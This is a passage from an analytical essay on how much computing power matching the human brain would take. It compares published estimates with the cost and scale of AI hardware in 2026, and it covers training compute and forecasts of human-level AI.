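Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, would cap the computing power needed to match the brain only if the brain worked like an ordinary computer, because in theory a machine can do long calculations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith was persuaded less by the principle itself than by how far above this minimum the brain appears to operate. A single spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Christiano was also very confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, its main fuel,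 to do work worth one FLOP. Since the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, that would put the requirement below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Most of the experts Carlsmith cites on this point thought the true requirement was far below the Landauer figure, but some disagreed.

### What he concluded

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) says it is "more likely than not" that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could match the brain at its tasks if it ran the right software, though creating that software could be extremely difficult. He thinks it unlikely (below 10%) that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. The first estimate still allows for nearly a 50% chance that 10^15 FLOP/s is too little. The minimum needed could also be lower than all his estimates, because a more efficient design might need less computation.

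Carlsmith did not try to choose experts who were representative of their fields, and he warns that the way he found them probably favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. Many of them told him that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, came partly from gut feeling, their training, or wanting their own research to be important.

Neuroscience may not yet be able to settle the matter. Researchers cannot record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, and in most of the brain they don't know what task a given group of neurons performs. Better recordings might not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 1970s computer chip, in which they could observe and alter everything. The methods revealed patterns in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information.

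### Could the brain need much more?

The most direct way to get a higher number is to charge for every synapse at every time-step, as Kurzweil did, instead of for every spike. With steps of a millisecond and one operation per step, the cost is:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s

This is largely why Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking networks, 10^18, is higher than Carlsmith's whole range. Carlsmith replies that a synapse whose weight isn't changing has nothing to compute between spikes. Some brain simulations already work this way, updating neurons on a fixed schedule but synapses only when a spike arrives. His reply is convincing for the transmission of spikes but less so for learning, because a synapse's chemistry may keep changing after the spike has passed. A real computer might also do the unneeded computation anyway, since ordinary AI hardware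 spends much of its time multiplying by zero.

A larger dispute concerns dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its signals. Simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body, but experiments show that they can combine signals in more complicated ways and even produce spikes of their own. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues tested how much this might matter by training an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each, and Carlsmith estimates that running such a network takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

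Carlsmith takes the result seriously but doesn't give it much weight on its own. The researchers described the size of their network as an upper bound, and they aimed to predict individual spikes to the millisecond, which the brain's tasks may not require. A system that takes a lot of computation to predict also doesn't necessarily do much useful computation itself. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits, which would be a more decisive test. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

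Amodei offered a more general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one 10-FLOP operation to the total uses 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own 10-FLOP operation before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, the number of these operations can't exceed the number of inputs, so the total rises at most about elevenfold.

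This argument doesn't fit well with Carlsmith's reply about time-steps, because it assumes that the program already processes every input at every step. If the program processes inputs only when spikes arrive, the branches can account for most of the computation, and he accepts that they could raise the total a hundredfold or more. A moderate number of branches would still keep the estimate within his range. With 100 branches per neuron, 10 operations per branch and 1,000 steps per second, each neuron needs 10^6 FLOP/s, the most he allows for firing decisions. With 1,000 branches per neuron, the whole brain would need 10^18 FLOP/s.

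In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^21 FLOP/s, including possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. That is roughly 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, close to the computation required by Beniaguev's network. Carlsmith lists Dettmers's estimate among earlier ones without examining it.

### Could it need much less?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system that can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method but lowers the maximum number of spikes from 10^15 to 10^14 per second and allows one operation for each. He cites a proposal that dendrites' spikes carry out simple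 logic, "basically just some ANDs and ORs", which would take much less than one operation per spike. If dendrites did nothing else, estimates like Dettmers's would be far too high, but Byrnes strongly suspects that they do other things too.

He would also divide the result by a large factor, perhaps 100, because simulating a machine takes much more computing than doing the machine's job directly. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, the Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz, and a 25-megahertz PC in the 1990s could imitate it well enough to play its games. A programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC.

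Carlsmith warns that his own method of counting synapses could overstate the brain's computing power. He compares it to estimating the speed of a V100 chip, which has 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Somebody who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its real speed. He found the reasons for expecting lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones, partly because it is easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary.

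When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI that matches people would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, much more than he estimated. The forecasters were asked about a less capable AI than his, which makes the gap harder to explain. Byrnes's estimate assumes that developers already know how to build the system and have spent a few years making it more efficient. He doesn't justify the factor of 100, and nobody can calculate the real saving without knowing which algorithms the brain uses.

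## Has hardware reached the brain's level, and is it no longer the bottleneck?

Repeating AI Impacts' 2017 calculation with a more recent AI chip suggests that hardware can probably now match a brain's computing power at the cost of a human, if the group's estimate for the brain is right. But a developer who can afford to run that much computation may still lack the memory to use it, the much larger amount of computation needed for training, or the right software.

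### The calculation behind the 30% forecast

AI Impacts started with a person who costs $100 an hour. Hardware often lasts about three years, or 26,000 hours, so a machine that works around the clock for the same money could cost $2.6 million. The group put the brain at 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, its TEPS estimate converted into arithmetic. Dividing by $2.6 million gives H, the computing power that each dollar must buy:

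H = 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar

In November 2017, AI Impacts estimated that a billion FLOP/s cost between $0.03 and $3 on GPUs. That gives C, the computing power a dollar actually bought:

C = 0.3 to 30 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar

The two ranges overlap. The cheapest hardware of 2017 was already seven times better than the lowest requirement, while the most expensive was more than 400 times too weak for the highest. To turn these gaps into years, AI Impacts assumed that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor R of between 1.16 and 1.78 a year, or tenfold every 4 to 16 years:

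Years until human-level hardware = log(H ÷ C) ÷ log R

Earliest: log(0.4 × 10^10 ÷ 30 × 10^9) ÷ log 1.16 ≈ −14 years

Latest: log(13 × 10^10 ÷ 0.3 × 10^9) ÷ log 1.16 ≈ 41 years

Counting from 2017, the crossing falls between 2003 and 2058. Both dates assume the slow growth rate, because slower growth puts the crossing further from 2017 in either direction. At the fast rate, the same gaps would put it between about 2014 and 2028.

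AI Impacts then repeated the calculation with probability distributions instead of end points. This placed the crossing between 14 years earlier and 22 years later, or between 31 years earlier and 99 years later with a much wider set of estimates for the brain. The calculated chance that the crossing had already happened was 20% to 40%, and the published 30% is the middle of that range.

### The same calculation with a newer chip

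NVIDIA's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has become the standard unit for counting AI hardware. Buyers have typically paid around $30,000 for one. Its speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number, since shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to multiply. At that price, AI Impacts' $2.6 million buys about 87 chips:

| Length of each number | Speed of one H100 (FLOP/s) | FLOP/s per dollar | FLOP/s for $2.6 million |
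|---|---|---|---|
| 64 or 32 bits | 7 × 10^13 | 0.2 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^15 |
| 16 bits | 10^15 | 3 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^16 |
| 8 bits | 2 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^17 |
| *AI Impacts' requirement* | | *0.4 to 13 × 10^10* | *10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17* |

With long numbers, the H100 falls just short of the bottom of the range. With 16-bit numbers it is slightly above the middle (on a logarithmic scale), and with 8-bit numbers it is within a factor of two of the top. The price matters less than the precision, since at 16 bits the H100 would be inside the range at any price from about $8,000 to $260,000.

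The lower rows give a fairer comparison, because nothing suggests that neurons compute to sixteen decimal places, and AI companies routinely run their models on 8-bit numbers. A strict comparison would use the top row, because AI Impacts converted TEPS into FLOP/s with TOP500 scores, which measure 64-bit arithmetic. Cheaper hardware also exists. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that cost $1,600 at its launch in 2022, performs 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. That is 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, well inside the range even without going below 32-bit precision.

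These figures leave out servers, networking and electricity, though electricity is a small part of the cost. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 700 watts for each H100 equivalent. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for each H100 equivalent would cost less than $2,000 over three years. The article also reported that the newer B300 had replaced the H100 as NVIDIA's main source of AI revenue, so a buyer in 2026 would probably get more for the money than the table shows.

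If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, a single H100 could match the brain's computing power for little more than $1 an hour. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a network of spiking neurons is 10^18 FLOP/s. Computing at that rate would cost $600 to $1,100 an hour, several times the $100 an hour that AI Impacts uses for a human.

### How the old forecasts turned out

Grace collected several forecasts in 2015 and worked out others from the prices of the time. At H100 prices, with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers except where noted, they compare with 2026 as follows:

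| Forecast | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: a brain's worth of computing for $1,000 | 2020s | Reached, by the RTX 4090 at 32 bits |
| Grace, from Kurzweil's 10^16 FLOP/s: $100 an hour | About 2019 | Reached: $6 to $11 an hour |
| Grace, from Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 FLOP/s: $100 an hour | 2027 | $600 to $1,100 an hour |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million | 2019 to 2042 | 15 to 30 times too expensive |
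| Sandberg and Bostrom: 10^22 FLOP/s for $1 million | 2033 to 2068 | At least 150,000 times too expensive |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: 10^25 FLOP/s for $1 million | 2044 to 2087 | At least 150 million times too expensive |

Moravec's original date has held up well. In 2009 he postponed it by a decade or more because he thought costs had been falling more slowly since 1990, and the later date now looks too late. Sandberg and Bostrom got their earlier dates by assuming that prices would follow the trend for supercomputers, but the hardware was not available by 2019, the first of those dates. Their later dates, which follow the trend for ordinary computers, are still possible.

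Moravec expected supercomputers to be powerful enough to match the human brain by about 2008, but he wrongly thought nobody would waste machines costing tens of millions of dollars on work that any human could do. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace disagreed, because a machine that replaces a well-paid worker would be worth about $1 million. AI companies have since spent far more than that.

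Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Prometheus site held it in May 2026, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the number of brains that such hardware could match depends on the estimate:

| Estimate of one brain (FLOP/s) | Prometheus, May 2026 (7.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s) | All AI chips, January 2026 (1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s) |
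|---|---|---|
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 760,000 brains | 15 million brains |
| 10^18 (spikes and synapses) | 760 brains | 15,000 brains |
| 10^22 (voltages inside neurons) | 8% of a brain | 1.5 brains |
| 10^25 (chemistry inside neurons) | Less than 0.01% of a brain | 0.15% of a brain |

Hardware has clearly passed the brain's computing power if cost is ignored, unless a machine has to simulate what happens inside neurons. If the record for computing power at a single site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 10^22 FLOP/s in mid-2028.

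### Memory and the flow of data

A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s could still have too little memory to substitute for a brain. Storing one byte for each of the 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses in AI Impacts' count would take 180 to 320 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this would require 2,250 to 4,000 chips, at a cost of $2,600 to $4,600 an hour. By this measure, matching the brain costs thousands of times more than Carlsmith's figure for arithmetic suggests.

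Moving the data is also slow. In the time an H100 takes to read one byte from its main memory, it can do about 300 operations on 16-bit numbers. A program that imitates synapses would do perhaps one operation with each connection strength it reads, leaving the chip's arithmetic circuits idle more than 99% of the time.

AI companies avoid much of this waste by handling many users' requests together. The chip reads each of the model's numbers once and applies it to every request in the batch. This works because most AI models use a large share of their numbers for every piece of text. In a brain, only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment, and different ones would fire in each simulated copy, so the copies could share fewer of these reads. A program that matched the brain's abilities without copying its synapses could avoid the problem, which is another reason emulation needs more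 hardware.

Even for ordinary AI models, FLOP/s has become a poor guide to what a chip can do. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. (Inference is the running of a trained model.) Li used the index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. AI Impacts had reason to want a measure based on communication, although a TEPS score doesn't show how well a machine runs AI models.

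### Running a system and creating one

Human-level hardware, as AI Impacts defines it, is enough to run a human-level AI that already exists. Creating one takes much more computation. A person who has lived for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, has had time to learn most of what an adult knows. On Carlsmith's central figure, that takes:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

Developers passed this amount some time ago. By outside estimates, training took about 3 × 10^23 operations for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, released in 2023. At full speed, Prometheus could do 10^24 operations, the estimate for one human lifetime, in 22 minutes. Over three months at 40% of full speed, it could do 2.4 × 10^27, or 2,400 times that estimate.

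Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a well-known 2020 forecast on Carlsmith's figures. She estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She guessed that it would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to run, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, because its designers would probably use hardware less efficiently than evolution had. She then estimated the computation needed to train it in several ways. One started from the 10^24 operations a brain performs in a human lifetime. Another added up the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10^41 operations, in case developers had to repeat evolution's search. She gave most weight to methods whose estimates fell between these two, which extrapolated from the amount of data neural networks need. Her median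 date was around 2050.

The gap between 10^24 and 10^41 is seventeen orders of magnitude, much wider than the range Carlsmith considered plausible for the brain's speed. The forecast therefore depends more on how efficiently a machine learns than on how fast a brain computes. Inefficient learning can also leave developers short of hardware even when they have plenty by the brain's standard. If their methods learn a thousand times less efficiently than a child, they need a thousand times as much computation to reach the same result.

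### Did the crossing pass without incident?

Grace thought that if hardware had already "uneventfully passed" the human level, people could begin to doubt that hardware is even fairly important, and might expect human-level AI to take longer.

The result depends on how much computing power the brain needs. Carlsmith's central estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s, which cost $100 an hour in 2015 at the prices Grace used. On that estimate, hardware matching the brain reached human cost in the year she wrote. She calculated that on Moravec's estimate it had done so in about 2009. No human-level AI appeared in either year, which is good evidence against the view that enough hardware produces human-level AI almost at once. But if the brain needs 10^18 FLOP/s, hardware has still not reached human cost, and that view has not yet been tested.

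AI has advanced since 2015, but it does not yet match people at everything. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Working without human input, it studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000. Such work used to take a skilled person a lot of time. However, in the October issue, Stewart (2026) reported that the best models could not yet automate AI research on Epoch AI's InnovationEval test.

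If both hardware and software matter, one would expect a delay of about a decade between affordable hardware and capable AI. AI Impacts had made a related point in its forecast, which said that human-level AI could arrive before both hardware and software are as good as the brain's, because better hardware can make up for worse software. Today's systems seem to fit that description, since developers train them with thousands of lifetimes of computation.

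### The case that hardware is far too expensive

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) that hardware would remain a serious obstacle. They entered the essay in a competition run by Open Philanthropy, which had defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. They multiplied their probabilities for ten steps and got 0.4%. They gave the lowest probability, 16%, to the cost of running such an AI falling below $25 an hour for each human it replaced.

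Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI in the drug industry, and Ted Sanders, an OpenAI engineer with a doctorate in applied physics, estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They thought computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain. They expected hardware to improve by at most two orders of magnitude in 15 years, because transistors are approaching physical limits and nothing is ready to replace them.

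Their comparison with hardware was reasonable. At $25 an hour, three years' pay would buy 22 H100s, and they estimate that the brain has roughly 2,000 to 50,000 times as much computing power as those chips. But their estimate for the brain is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. If Carlsmith is right, hardware has already met their cost target. They partly allowed for this by giving an 80% chance that AGI would need computing power within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction, which is why they gave the step 16% instead of something close to zero.

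Software has also reduced costs much faster than hardware could. According to Stewart, David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in less than two years, which is as much as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected from hardware in fifteen years. Even AI Impacts' fast rate for hardware is only 1.78-fold a year, so most of the fall must have come from something other than hardware. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sceptics, because these performance levels are well below "nearly all valuable work", and the first AI to reach that level may be expensive.

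### What was holding AI back in 2026?

OpenAI's records offer some evidence about which resource was scarce. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

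The slow period in OpenAI's pretraining suggests that computing power was not the main limit on the company's progress. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models still became much more capable, mostly through later stages of training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

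In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) explained the sudden change by arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research, and began using idle computing power. The timing is consistent with this, since a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president described as the product of two years of research, appeared around March 2026. If gw is right, OpenAI had hardware that its methods could not use well until its software improved. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected instead that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that the company had only a small amount of text to test on.

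The chip market suggests that hardware is still a bottleneck. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Yet Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Reasoning models add to this demand because they write many more tokens for each answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) credited them with a speed-up on three of the four measures of AI progress it examined. Because these models become more capable by computing for longer, developers have a new use for additional chips.

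The hardware shortage limits how many AI systems can run at once. Stewart reported an estimate by Li that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of the best models at the same time. Working without breaks, these copies would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The same chips could run almost 2 billion copies of models that need less computing power.
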